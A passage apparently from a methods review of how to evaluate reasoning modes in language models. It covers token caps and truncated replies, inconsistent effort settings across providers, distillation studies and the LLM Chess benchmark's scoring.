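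At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Challenging a claim that is a bluff with probability p earns 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is one third. In the exact solution, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with any other number, and they spread their bluffs evenly over claims of 3 to 6. One third of the claims at each of those levels are then bluffs, so an opponent gains nothing on average by challenging or by holding back.

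Players with a 1 or a 2 make up a third of all cases, so the overall bluff rate is 1/3. But the paper measured bluffing only among players holding 1, 2 or 3, and their equilibrium rate is 2/3. The first version gave this group's target as 0.340, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived from payoffs the program never used. They reported that the models' bluff rate came within 4% of that target by the last two rounds.

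This agreement was accidental. The wrong target was close to the overall equilibrium rate, and the parser's default claims of 1, which counted as honest, pulled the measured rate down towards it. In the corrected data for the last two rounds, the rate is 0.344 with the default moves and 0.515 without them. The genuine rate also rose and fell over the ten rounds rather than moving steadily towards any value.

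Models still differed widely after the correction, with bluff rates for low numbers ranging from 0.109 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.732 for Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five models with enough genuine replies. But the correction removed the evidence that these rates reflect equilibrium reasoning. A single fixed bluff rate for each model predicted new games at least as well as the game-theoretic models did, and Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, the reverse of the equilibrium strategy. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini made too few valid moves to include, so the data cannot show whether reasoning makes a model bluff more or less.

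The audit also found a default value outside the parser. In runs where the prompt described the game in plain or formal terms, the analysis program had looked for the moves in a field that did not exist and had recorded the missing data as a bluff rate of zero. The first version had therefore reported that Claude Haiku stopped bluffing under those prompts. With the moves restored, the wording made no difference to Claude Haiku's bluff rate and raised GPT-4o-mini's eightfold.

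### Checks for missing answers

The share of replies that hit the cap shows how far off a score could be. In Nie and colleagues' run with reasoning and a 512-token cap, 37% of replies finished with a correct answer. Without the cap, the score could have been anywhere from about 37%, if all the unfinished replies were going to be wrong, to almost 100%. If only 3% of replies hit the cap, the range is 3 points wide.

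*Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of how models explore a scene through images, excludes a score from its ranking if more than 15% of the replies hit the output limit or were cut short for similar reasons. That threshold may be strict enough for a rough ranking, but a comparison of reasoning on and off needs a lower one because the difference in scores is often less than 15 points.

Dropping the cut-off replies makes the measurement worse, because harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so the replies that finish come mostly from easier problems. On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 99.0% of the finished replies were correct, but the score was about 93% with 2,048 tokens, when nearly all replies finished. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, handles this better by counting replies that run out of tokens as errors and reporting accuracy on the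 valid replies separately. It keeps both apart from requests that returned nothing.

Researchers also need to know the share of replies that the harness could not parse, because even a complete reply can be unparseable. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3 8B's outputs with three rules for finding the answer and got results from 54.6% to 90.4%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun looked for default moves in the games by comparing each recorded action with the action in the raw reply, and dropped a model's rating in any game where fewer than half of its recorded actions matched. This works only if the harness stores the raw replies, since a default defection looks the same as a real one in the list of moves.

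Running the test again with a higher token limit shows whether the limit caused the failures. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), 413 of 15,385 replies were cut off because of their length. The researchers reran 408 of these requests with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and 341 of the new replies ended in a valid answer. Rerunning only the failures gives those questions a second attempt, so it is not quite the same as running the whole test at the higher limit. Verma advises raising the limit on a separate sample of questions until almost no replies reach it and the score levels off.

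Turning reasoning off also recovers missing answers, but it changes what the test measures. *Same question, different history* (2026), which compares models' answers about history across languages, got complete answers from the reasoning model GLM-5.1 in only 23% of cases with reasoning on and 95% with it off. Turning it off was reasonable for that study, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of reasoning.

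### When the capped score is the right one

A higher cap does not always produce an answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open reasoning models on programming tasks with a generous cap of 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and test, more than half of the replies were still reasoning when they reached it. Of all the replies that ran out this way, 94% contained a loop, in which the model repeated the same text at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. More tokens would probably have bought more repetition, as with the models in the counting experiment that kept recounting when given four times the room. (Twist and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which may itself encourage loops, so the rate could be lower at ordinary settings.)

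A reply that ends without any code doesn't give a programmer what they asked for, so it is fair to count it as a failure whatever the cause. Turning reasoning off sometimes gave competitive results simply because the model then produced a program, but reasoning still helped the stronger models on hard tasks.

Cost and waiting time also limit how many tokens a service can use per reply. A service limited to 512 tokens should run Qwen3 8B without reasoning on problems like those in GSM8K, and the score of 56.9% with reasoning accurately measures how the model would perform with reasoning on under that limit. On the date questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a service that allows 2,048 tokens gains about 30 points by turning reasoning on. Capped scores are useful for these decisions as long as researchers state the cap and do not present the result as the most the model can do.

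None of this justifies inserting a default action when a model doesn't reply. A game can have a rule that a player who fails to reply in time loses the round, and a harness can apply that rule to every model. Recording the missing reply as a defection instead gives that player 5 points whenever its opponent cooperates.

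## Comparisons across model families with unequal settings

Even when every reply finishes, two models at similar settings can reason for very different lengths. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave models from five developers 100 moral dilemmas, with reasoning off and then with light reasoning. One model averaged 33 reasoning tokens per reply and another 2,639. If reasoning changes the second model's answers more, the cause could be the model or the extra tokens.

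### Moral judgments at five light settings

One of the dilemmas was the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one worker and saves five. Each model answered every dilemma three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

| Model | Reasoning "off" | Reasoning on | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no thinking | budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% |
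| GPT-5.5 | effort "none" | effort "medium" | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | level "minimal" | level "low" | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | switched off | switched on | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | switched off | switched on | 2,639 | 9% |

Madur describes these as each provider's lightest reasoning settings but does not treat them as equal. The providers offer different controls (a token budget, effort tiers, thinking levels or a plain switch), and the billed tokens differ by a factor of 80. Ranking the five models by how many verdicts changed would therefore mix the effect of turning reasoning on with the effect of how much each model reasoned. Comparing each model's own verdicts with and without reasoning avoids this problem.

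Two of the settings do not quite match their descriptions. GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort, although it also has a low setting. Gemini 3 Flash still did a little reasoning in its "off" condition, which may be one reason so few of its verdicts changed.

Token count alone does not explain the order, since Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts. Chance probably accounts for some of the changes. Within a single mode, a model's three replies disagreed on up to seven of the 100 dilemmas, so a few majority verdicts might have changed if Madur had run the same mode again.

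Chance also affects the study's most interesting result. The models disagreed on 21 dilemmas with reasoning off, and on these the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning on. Madur calls this suggestive, because the result would not survive a correction for the study's number of comparisons. Madur also chose these dilemmas because the models had disagreed on them, and any disagreement that arose by chance would tend to disappear in a second run, with or without reasoning. Repeating the run with reasoning off would show how much of the rise to expect from chance.

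### One effort label with several meanings

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), accepts the same effort labels for every model and translates them into the settings each provider offers. The table shows some of the translations listed on the *Reasoning* page of Inspect's documentation.

| Model or service | "Low" | "Medium" | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 to 4.5, Gemini 2.5 | 4,096 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
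| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | level "low" | level "medium" | level "high" |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "low", which DeepSeek runs as "high" | level "high" | level "high" |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | level "high" | level "high" | level "high" |
| OpenRouter, for models that need a budget | 20% of the output cap | 50% of the cap | 80% of the cap |

Low, medium and high effort are three different settings for GPT-5.6 but the same setting for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a chart of scores at each level would show DeepSeek's one setting three times. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, the number of reasoning tokens for each label depends on the output cap. "Medium" means 2,000 reasoning tokens under a cap of 4,000 and 16,000 under a cap of 32,000, so raising the cap to let the model finish its answers also gives it more reasoning tokens.

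The effect of setting reasoning to "none" also varies by model. It turns reasoning off in Claude Opus 5 but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons. GPT-6 Astra returns an error, and Gemini's Pro models keep reasoning while Inspect logs a warning. Leaving the setting blank doesn't equalize reasoning either, because the providers' defaults range from no reasoning for Mistral Medium 3.5 to the maximum for Kimi K3.

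Even when both conditions use the same weights, turning reasoning on or off can change other settings. GPT-5.5 doesn't allow the temperature to be set when it reasons at its default effort, but does when reasoning is off. If an experimenter requests temperature zero in both conditions, Inspect drops the setting from the reasoning condition and issues a warning. This can matter because *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a study of how models track other people's beliefs, reports that setting the temperature to zero directly affected its scores.

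### ReasonLab's step and plateau

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) defines its own effort levels. Its harness allows 4,096 tokens for the answer and adds 1,024 tokens for reasoning at low effort, 8,192 at medium and 24,576 at high. Its "medium" is smaller than Inspect's. The study ran 18 models in 27 configurations on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions, with one answer per question. The questions came from ten test sets on subjects from medicine to industrial sensors.

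They also compared eight prompting techniques on 12 of the configurations. In models not using a reasoning mode, five prompts asking for step-by-step work raised the average score by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference between them. In models that were already reasoning, the same five prompts changed the score by at most about half a point.

Before measuring the effect of turning reasoning on, Preet and colleagues checked the logs to see whether the "off" setting stopped it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced no reasoning tokens at that setting. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no "off" setting, so the researchers used those two only to compare reasoning budgets. The table gives percentage scores for the three models that had an "off" setting.

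| Model | Questions | Off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4,348 | 61.20 | 73.37 | 73.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4,348 | 56.16 (partly on) | 72.54 | 73.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,569 | 68.11 | 68.11 | 70.22 |

The researchers describe a steep gain when reasoning is enabled (12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude), followed by a plateau. The four models gained only 0.48 to 2.10 points from low to medium effort, even though the budget increased eightfold.

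GPT-5.4 fits this description well, since 12.2 points of its 12.7-point gain came at low effort. Claude doesn't fit it, because it gained nothing at low effort, even though it used 406 reasoning tokens per question. Its whole 2.10-point improvement came with the larger budget. Preet and colleagues count that improvement twice, as the effect of enabling reasoning and as the effect of expanding it.

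At medium effort, the models used on average only 7% to 20% of their token budget, from 590 tokens for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers argue that raising a cap the models do not reach cannot help. This is a good reason to expect little from going beyond medium on these questions, but it is a weaker explanation of the small gains between low and medium. Average use rose by 342 to 788 tokens per question from low to medium, so the low budget probably did limit the models on some questions. Averages are also weak evidence about the hardest questions, where a model that uses 590 tokens on average might still run out.

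The evidence for a plateau is also limited to multiple-choice questions and to budgets between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at high effort, answering six of the test sets at that level and two at other effort levels.

### Whether some models reason without writing it down

The gain from turning reasoning on was six times as large for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues suggest that some models may already do much of the reasoning while generating a direct answer, so a reasoning trace partly exposes this computation rather than adding to it. They warn that, if so, ranking models by their reasoning variants alone would favour visible reasoning over better reasoning. They say their data are consistent with this idea but do not establish it.

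Developers can train a model this way. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model first reasons about a multiple-choice question and then gives a probability for each option. The same model is then trained to give those probabilities in its first answer token, without reasoning. The method doesn't need an outside source of correct answers, but improvement stalls because the questions the model writes for itself tend to be too easy. In the study of "some" and "or", the gap between OLMo 3's modes shrank, which also suggests that reasoning habits can carry over into direct answers. Neither result shows that this happened in Claude Sonnet 4.

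A simpler explanation for Claude's small gain is that the model may have written some working before its answer even with reasoning off. The prompt asked for only a letter, but the model had 4,096 tokens available. A check for reasoning tokens would miss this working, just as it missed Claude Sonnet 4.6 counting in prose in Dai and Fan's experiment. ReasonLab stores the length of every answer, so the researchers could check how much Claude wrote in that setting.

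GPT-5.4's large gain could be partly an effect of format, because a model that has learned to answer after a reasoning trace may do unusually badly without one. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests how models decide whether to intervene in a situation. Removing the reasoning made the base model intervene almost every time. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, while keeping the first half of the reasoning moved decisions back towards the originals. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, but deleting it exaggerated how much.

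The ranking of Claude and GPT-5.4 probably does reverse when the reasoning setting changes. Claude led by about 7 points with reasoning off and trailed by about 4 at medium effort. However, Claude answered 779 fewer questions, exactly the size of the medical test set CURE-Bench, which suggests that it wasn't tested on that set. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 could have matched Claude on the other nine sets only if it scored below 30% on CURE-Bench, not much better than guessing. At medium effort, Claude could have kept its lead on those nine sets only if GPT-5.4 scored above 91% on CURE-Bench.

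A correct answer counts the same whether or not the model wrote out its working, so this reversal is not evidence of a bias towards visible reasoning. If Claude did some of the work silently, its score already includes the benefit. Ranking models by how much reasoning improves their scores would be unfair to a model that works silently, because its strong direct answers leave less room for improvement. Ranking only the reasoning variants hides Claude's likely advantage for someone who needs an immediate answer.

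### Other differences between families

Training data and architecture can matter as much as reasoning. In ReasonLab, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 62.4% and its older Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.4% on the same 3,569 questions, and neither model used a reasoning mode. Maverick activates 17 billion parameters for each token, while the older model has 405 billion, so size does not explain Maverick's 10-point lead. If Maverick had been a reasoning model, readers could easily have credited that lead to its reasoning.

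Developers also train their models differently after the base model is finished. An earlier version of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) claimed that training for reasoning made models worse at emotional support, because o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about two points below various chat models. The researchers then ran 11 tests, each comparing the same model with thinking on and off, found no effect, and retracted the claim. The three reasoning models do score lower, but the tests provide no evidence that the reasoning mode is the cause.

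"Reasoning" can refer to different interventions even within one study. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compared Qwen3's non-thinking and thinking variants, varied GPT-5's thinking budget, and told Llama 3.1 to reason before answering. Qwen3 gained about 5 points, while Llama 3.1 fell from 30.0% to 27.4%. The drop shows how prompting affected Llama, but not how Llama would respond to the training that Qwen3 received.

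Researchers often cannot see the reasoning they want to compare. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared visible text with billed tokens. Models with downloadable weights returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, about what one would expect if no text was missing. Gemini models returned about 1, and OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's returned about 0.3, which suggests that users saw only a summary.

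Unequal settings can distort an analysis of reasoning traces. Madur searched the traces for words associated with ethical theories and checked whether the most frequent theory matched the one the model said it had applied. The two matched in 92% of cases for DeepSeek but only 24% for Claude. All 298 DeepSeek traces contained such words, but only 25 of Claude's 286 did. Claude's traces were short and summary-like and tended to paraphrase. Madur rightly warns against taking the 24% figure as evidence that Claude misreports its reasons.

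### Token efficiency

Nous Research measured how many tokens different models use for the same task, using a small set of trivial questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Models with downloadable weights generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on trivial questions such as the capital of Australia. Public weights are not the cause, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also downloadable and used among the fewest tokens of the models tested.

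A longer reasoning trace need not contain more useful steps. In one problem, the numbers of apples on six trees form an arithmetic sequence, the largest number is twice the smallest, and the total is 990. If the smallest is *a*, the average is 1.5*a* and the total is 9*a*, so *a* is 110 and the largest is 220. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on this problem, while gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both found the answer, but gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result far fewer times.

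The token counts also need checking. Nous Research found that the reported number of reasoning tokens covered only the reasoning summary for some Claude models, and exceeded the number of tokens in the whole reply for some other models. It therefore relied mainly on total billed tokens. Madur's figure of 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be too low if it also covered only the summary, although Madur describes it as the number billed.

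A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more if its price per token is higher. At July 2025 prices, closed models often wrote so much less on the trivial questions that they made up for their higher price per token. On mathematics, where most models wrote similar amounts, the models with the highest prices usually cost the most. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models on newly collected questions, plots tokens rather than prices because prices change, but a customer choosing between models also needs to know the cost.

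### One teacher and two kinds of answer

Researchers who train the models themselves can remove many of the differences between families. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model, Qwen3 235B, answer every training question twice, with reasoning on and off. At each of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they then trained identical Qwen2.5 base models on either the reasoned or the direct answers. The table shows how many more points the student models scored when trained on 1.3 million general examples with reasoning traces instead of direct answers.

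| Type of task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |

Training on the traces helped student models with 3 billion or more parameters on every type of task. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4%, slightly above the 53.6% of a 14-billion-parameter student trained on direct answers.

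Results were less favourable when the training set contained only mathematics, and the smallest student did worse with traces on all four types of task, including both kinds of mathematics. On general open-ended tasks, traces lowered the score at every size, by 23.6 points in the smallest student and 1.6 in the largest. Students that learned from direct answers to the same mathematics questions still did well on general tasks, so training only on mathematics does not by itself explain the loss.

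Traces were also 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers, so both training and use take more computation. When Boizard and colleagues compared student models at equal computation, a larger model trained on direct answers usually matched or outperformed a smaller one trained on traces. Traces were competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, in students with at least 7 billion parameters.

The researchers conclude that, in terms of efficiency, the answer format predicts the value of reasoning better than the subject does. At equal size, a 7-billion-parameter student gained the most on multiple-choice mathematics, but reasoning made replies about 10 to 15 times longer on multiple-choice tasks and only about 7 times longer on open-ended ones.

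The design does not isolate the effect of the traces quite as well as the researchers say. A teacher that reasons probably gets more answers right, so the students trained on its reasoning may have learned from better answers as well as longer ones. Training only on questions that the teacher answered correctly in both modes would remove this difference.

Student models improved at mathematics but kept their replies short when a quarter to a half of their training examples contained reasoning traces, shuffled among direct answers. Learning from written reasoning can thus improve answers given without a long trace, which makes Preet and colleagues' suggestion more plausible. Traces for wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for right answers, so a model may use more tokens than one from another family partly because it fails more often, not because it reasons more thoroughly.

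Distillation experiments cannot show how much reasoning adds to a model trained by reinforcement learning. Boizard and colleagues trained their student models to imitate another model's reasoning traces instead of reinforcing the students' own successful attempts, and Yue and colleagues found that distillation and reinforcement learning can have different effects.

Boizard and colleagues defend their choice of distillation on the grounds that it works better for small models. In DeepSeek's tests, a distilled model averaged 71.55 and a similar one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45, while Mistral reported a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. These figures show which method produces higher scores, but not that reinforcement learning would help on the same tasks as distillation or begin to help at the same model size.

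The 7-billion-parameter threshold may also depend on the teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that stronger teachers do not reliably produce better students, and that training on DeepSeek-R1's traces often helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model very little. Boizard and colleagues reproduced their main findings with a second teacher and Gemma 3 students, so the findings are less likely to be specific to one teacher-student pairing, but none of their students had more than 14 billion parameters.

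### What to report in a comparison across families

ReasonLab's results for GPT-5.4 are a nearly complete entry for such a table. At medium effort, the model scored 73.9% (95% confidence interval 72.7 to 75.3) and used 590 of an allowed 8,192 reasoning tokens per question. With reasoning off, it scored 61.2%, and the logs contain no reasoning tokens. The entry still lacks the total number of output tokens, which matters because the model can do its working in the answer instead, and the cost per question with the date of the prices.

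If a model's reasoning cannot be turned off, the table should leave its non-reasoning score blank instead of using an older chat model's score. *FlagEval Findings Report* uses "non-thinking counterpart" both for the same model with thinking off and for a separate chat model built on the same base, so readers need to know which one each row contains.

Uncertainty estimates should account for the choice of models as well as the choice of questions. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested 19 reasoning models and 16 others on 201 Japanese riddles. The reasoning models solved 19.25% and the others 9.42%, an odds ratio of 2.29 (95% interval 1.99 to 2.64). Treating all 7,035 answers as independent produces exactly that interval. But the answers come from only 35 models, some of them much better than others, and newer models tended to score higher. The interval is therefore too narrow for a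 claim about reasoning models in general.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave 38 models questions from a graduate economics exam, handles this better. Its main analysis covers 45,402 answers but calculates uncertainty assuming that answers from the same model, or to the same question, tend to be wrong together. Repeated runs help with another source of error, the variation in a single model's answers. The FlagEval team ran each problem four times and drew error bars for accuracy and tokens, but many of the bars were still too wide to rank neighbouring models clearly.

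## LLM Chess: games against a random player and an engine

A model must give dozens of valid replies to finish a game of chess, so it can lose by writing its moves incorrectly as well as by choosing bad ones. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play complete games against a program that picks legal moves at random, and also tested the best models against a chess engine. The reasoning models won far more games than the others. Most of the comparisons are between different model families, but the results also include one pair of models with the same weights and several models tested at more than one effort level, which come closer to showing what longer reasoning adds.

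### Three actions and a random opponent

The model plays Black. For each move, the harness starts a new conversation and offers three actions: see the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. A move names the starting and finishing squares, as in e7e5. The model loses if it gives three invalid replies at one point in the conversation or takes ten turns of conversation without moving. If each side has made 100 moves without a result, the game is a draw.

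The model doesn't see the earlier moves. Kolasani and colleagues reasoned that a chess engine can find the best move from the position alone, and in early trials, including the earlier moves made some models worse at following instructions.

Each model played at least 30 games against the random player. This opponent is extremely weak, with a rating of −122 on the scale LLM Chess uses for the engine, compared with 611 for the average chess.com user. The researchers used these games to check whether a model could finish a game at all before they paid for harder ones.

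The prompt ends with "Respond with the action", and many non-reasoning models responded with only the action. Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-4 Turbo wrote about six tokens per move, compared with 2,156 for OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort and 4,585 for DeepSeek-R1. Comparing reasoning models with these non-reasoning models therefore means comparing a long trace with almost no written reasoning.

### What the score combines

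The main score is

score = 0.5 × (wins − losses) / games + 0.5

so a draw is worth half a win. Two models show how much this one number mixes together. The table gives percentages of 30 games.

| Model | Won | Drew | Lost by checkmate | Lost through instruction-following errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 60.0 | 31.7 |

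For Qwen2.5-Max, the formula gives 0.5 × (0 − 0.033) + 0.5 = 0.483, and for R1 it gives 0.5 × (0.233 − 0.600) + 0.5 = 0.317.

Qwen's 48% score shows that it follows the protocol perfectly, but it is almost no evidence that Qwen plays chess well. Qwen never won, and its games lasted an average of 197 of the 200 possible half-moves. Two random players would also score about 50% against each other, so a model could get Qwen's result by picking from the list of legal moves without looking at the board.

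R1 plays better chess than Qwen but is much worse at following the harness's rules. Its lower score comes entirely from 18 forfeited games. It won seven of the 12 games it finished and drew the other five.

Kolasani and colleagues tested this interpretation by having R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each propose a reply, then having a non-reasoning model that follows instructions well write the final one. No game ended in a forfeit, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 mini alone scored only 30.4% and won none of its 84 games, so the wins most likely came from the reasoning models' moves.

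As in Tower of Hanoi, small differences in reliability add up over a long game. Suppose a model's replies are invalid 20% of the time, independently of each other, and three invalid replies in a row lose the game. The chance of a forfeit is then 0.8% per move, or 55% over 100 moves. A model with a 10% error rate would forfeit only about 10% of such games. Chess skill also matters, because a model that wins quickly has fewer chances to make a mistake. OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won all its games in about 20 moves of its own, whereas Qwen had to make nearly 100.

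Most of the errors were unrelated to chess. The 76 models produced 123 unreadable or wrong actions and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Some illegal moves came right after the harness had listed the legal ones.

The project's *LLM Chess Leaderboard* now also reports game duration, which is the share of the maximum length that a model's games reach without an interruption. It plots this against a win rate that ignores forfeits. Showing the two measures separately is clearer than combining them into one score. However, ignoring forfeits has the same drawback as dropping cut-off replies from a mathematics test, because a model has more opportunities to forfeit in a long, difficult game than in a quick win.

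### The gap between the two groups

Kolasani and colleagues report that reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and lost 24.4% through instruction-following errors. Non-reasoning models won 0.7% and lost 71.9% through such errors.

The average error rates published in LLM Chess match its results for individual models only if they include 35 models that lost every game through instruction-following errors. LLM Chess says the rates describe the 44 models that scored above zero, 15 of them reasoning models and 29 not. The table gives the averages with and without those 35 models, in per cent. The second row is an average of the paper's figures for each of the 44 models, some of which played more than 30 games.

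| Models included | Reasoning: won | Reasoning: lost through errors | Non-reasoning: won | Non-reasoning: lost through errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 45.4 | 24.4 | 0.7 | 71.9 |
| Only the 44 models above zero | 53 | 9 | 1 | 41 |

The gap in wins between reasoning and non-reasoning models is very large whichever models are included. The error rates depend much more on that choice, and about half of the non-reasoning models behind the 71.9% figure never finished a game.

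Training for reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can follow the protocol. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are among the 35 models that scored no points. QwQ wrote over 8,000 tokens per move and still lost every game because it gave invalid replies or ran out of turns. LLM Chess ran R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Ma and colleagues used in their NoThinking experiments, in a compressed form that may have made it less reliable.

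Forfeits only partly explain why non-reasoning models did badly. In the published averages, the random player checkmated them four times as often as they checkmated it (2.8% against 0.7%). GPT-4.1 forfeited only one of its 80 games, but the percentages imply that it won one and was checkmated in ten.

To judge the moves themselves, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish. It evaluates a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from the chess site Lichess turns an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

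W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A blunder lowers W by at least 30 percentage points, a mistake by 20 to 30, and an inaccuracy by 10 to 20. Losing a rook, worth about 500 centipawns, takes a player in a level position from 50% to 14%, which is a blunder. The same loss takes a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead from 97.5% to 86%, which is only an inaccuracy. The rates of these errors therefore depend partly on how one-sided the games are.

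| Share of moves | GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunders | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistakes | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Inaccuracies | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Stockfish's best move | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |

These rates cover only moves that the harness accepted, so they show a difference in chess play rather than in following the protocol. Comparing o4-mini at low and medium effort gives better evidence of the effect of reasoning than comparing o4-mini with GPT-4.1 mini, because those are different models.

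The group comparison supports the claim that reasoning models complete and win more of these games, but the two groups also differ in age and in the rest of their training. The non-reasoning group includes versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from 2023, while the oldest reasoning model is o1-preview from September 2024. Age can't fully explain the gap, though, because GPT-4.1 came out in the same week as o3 and scored 43.8%, while o3 scored 96.3% even at low effort.

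DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so the comparison between them is slightly better controlled. V3 won none of its 70 games and forfeited 67, while R1 won seven of 31 and forfeited 18. R1's extra training in following instructions may explain part of its lower forfeit rate.

Asking an ordinary model to think before it moves doesn't seem to be enough to improve its play. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* describes an early trial that prompted models to shortlist moves, consider the opponent's replies and rank the options again. The models wrote plausible-sounding analysis, but their results did not improve. The trial was informal and used models from 2024, before most of the reasoning models in the benchmark existed, but it suggests that training matters as well as the amount of text.

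### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off

The full results include one hybrid model tested both with and without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its thinking budget was 10,000 tokens. The wins and losses below are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 42 | 37 |
| Won | 2 | 9 |
| Drew | 30 | 28 |
| Lost by checkmate | 5 | 0 |
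| Lost through instruction-following errors | 5 | 0 |
| Score | 40.5% | 62.2% |
| Tokens per move | 263 | 671 |

The gain of 21.7 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Following the protocol better accounts for a smaller part of the gain. If the five forfeited games had been draws, like most of the others, the score with thinking off would have been 46.4%, and thinking would still have added about 16 points. Those points come from seven more wins and no losses by checkmate.

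This is the best evidence in the benchmark that a reasoning trace itself improves play, but it comes from one model from early 2025. Claude wrote 263 tokens per move even with thinking off, so it probably did some reasoning in its replies. A comparison with immediate answers might show a larger gain. The two runs may also have differed in temperature, because the researchers used their default of 0.3 only where a model accepted it.

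The gain is also smaller than one might expect from the group averages. With thinking on, Claude won only a quarter of its games against a random player, and 21 of the 37 games reached the move limit. It used 671 tokens on average, far below the budget, so a larger budget alone would probably have changed little.

### More effort and more timeouts

Several reasoning models played at more than one effort level. The model and prompt stayed the same while the length of reasoning changed, but there was no condition without reasoning. The table gives percentage scores against the random player and against the engine at its lowest level, which has a nominal rating of 250.

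| Opponent | Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | o3-mini | 37.5 | 67.0 | |
| Random player | Grok 3 Mini | 58.7 | | 86.4 |
| Random player | o4-mini | 70.9 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Random player | o1 | 78.7 | 91.2 | |
| Random player | o3 | 96.3 | 100.0 | |
| Engine, level 1 | o3-mini | 10.6 | 39.5 | 67.7 |
| Engine, level 1 | o4-mini | 30.3 | 53.8 | 61.1 |

The score rises with effort in every row. o4-mini used 680 tokens per move at low effort, 2,156 at medium and 5,695 at high. It never forfeited a game against the random player at any effort level, so its improvement there came from playing better chess. It won 43% of these games at low effort and 92% at high effort. Many of the low-effort games it didn't win were draws by stalemate or at the move limit. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, and a player who is far ahead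 can easily cause it by accident.

About half of o3-mini's gain from low to medium effort could come from fewer protocol forfeits. It forfeited 16 of 56 games at low effort and one of 44 at medium. Counting those forfeits as draws would bring the scores to 52% and 68%, a gap of 16 points instead of nearly 30.

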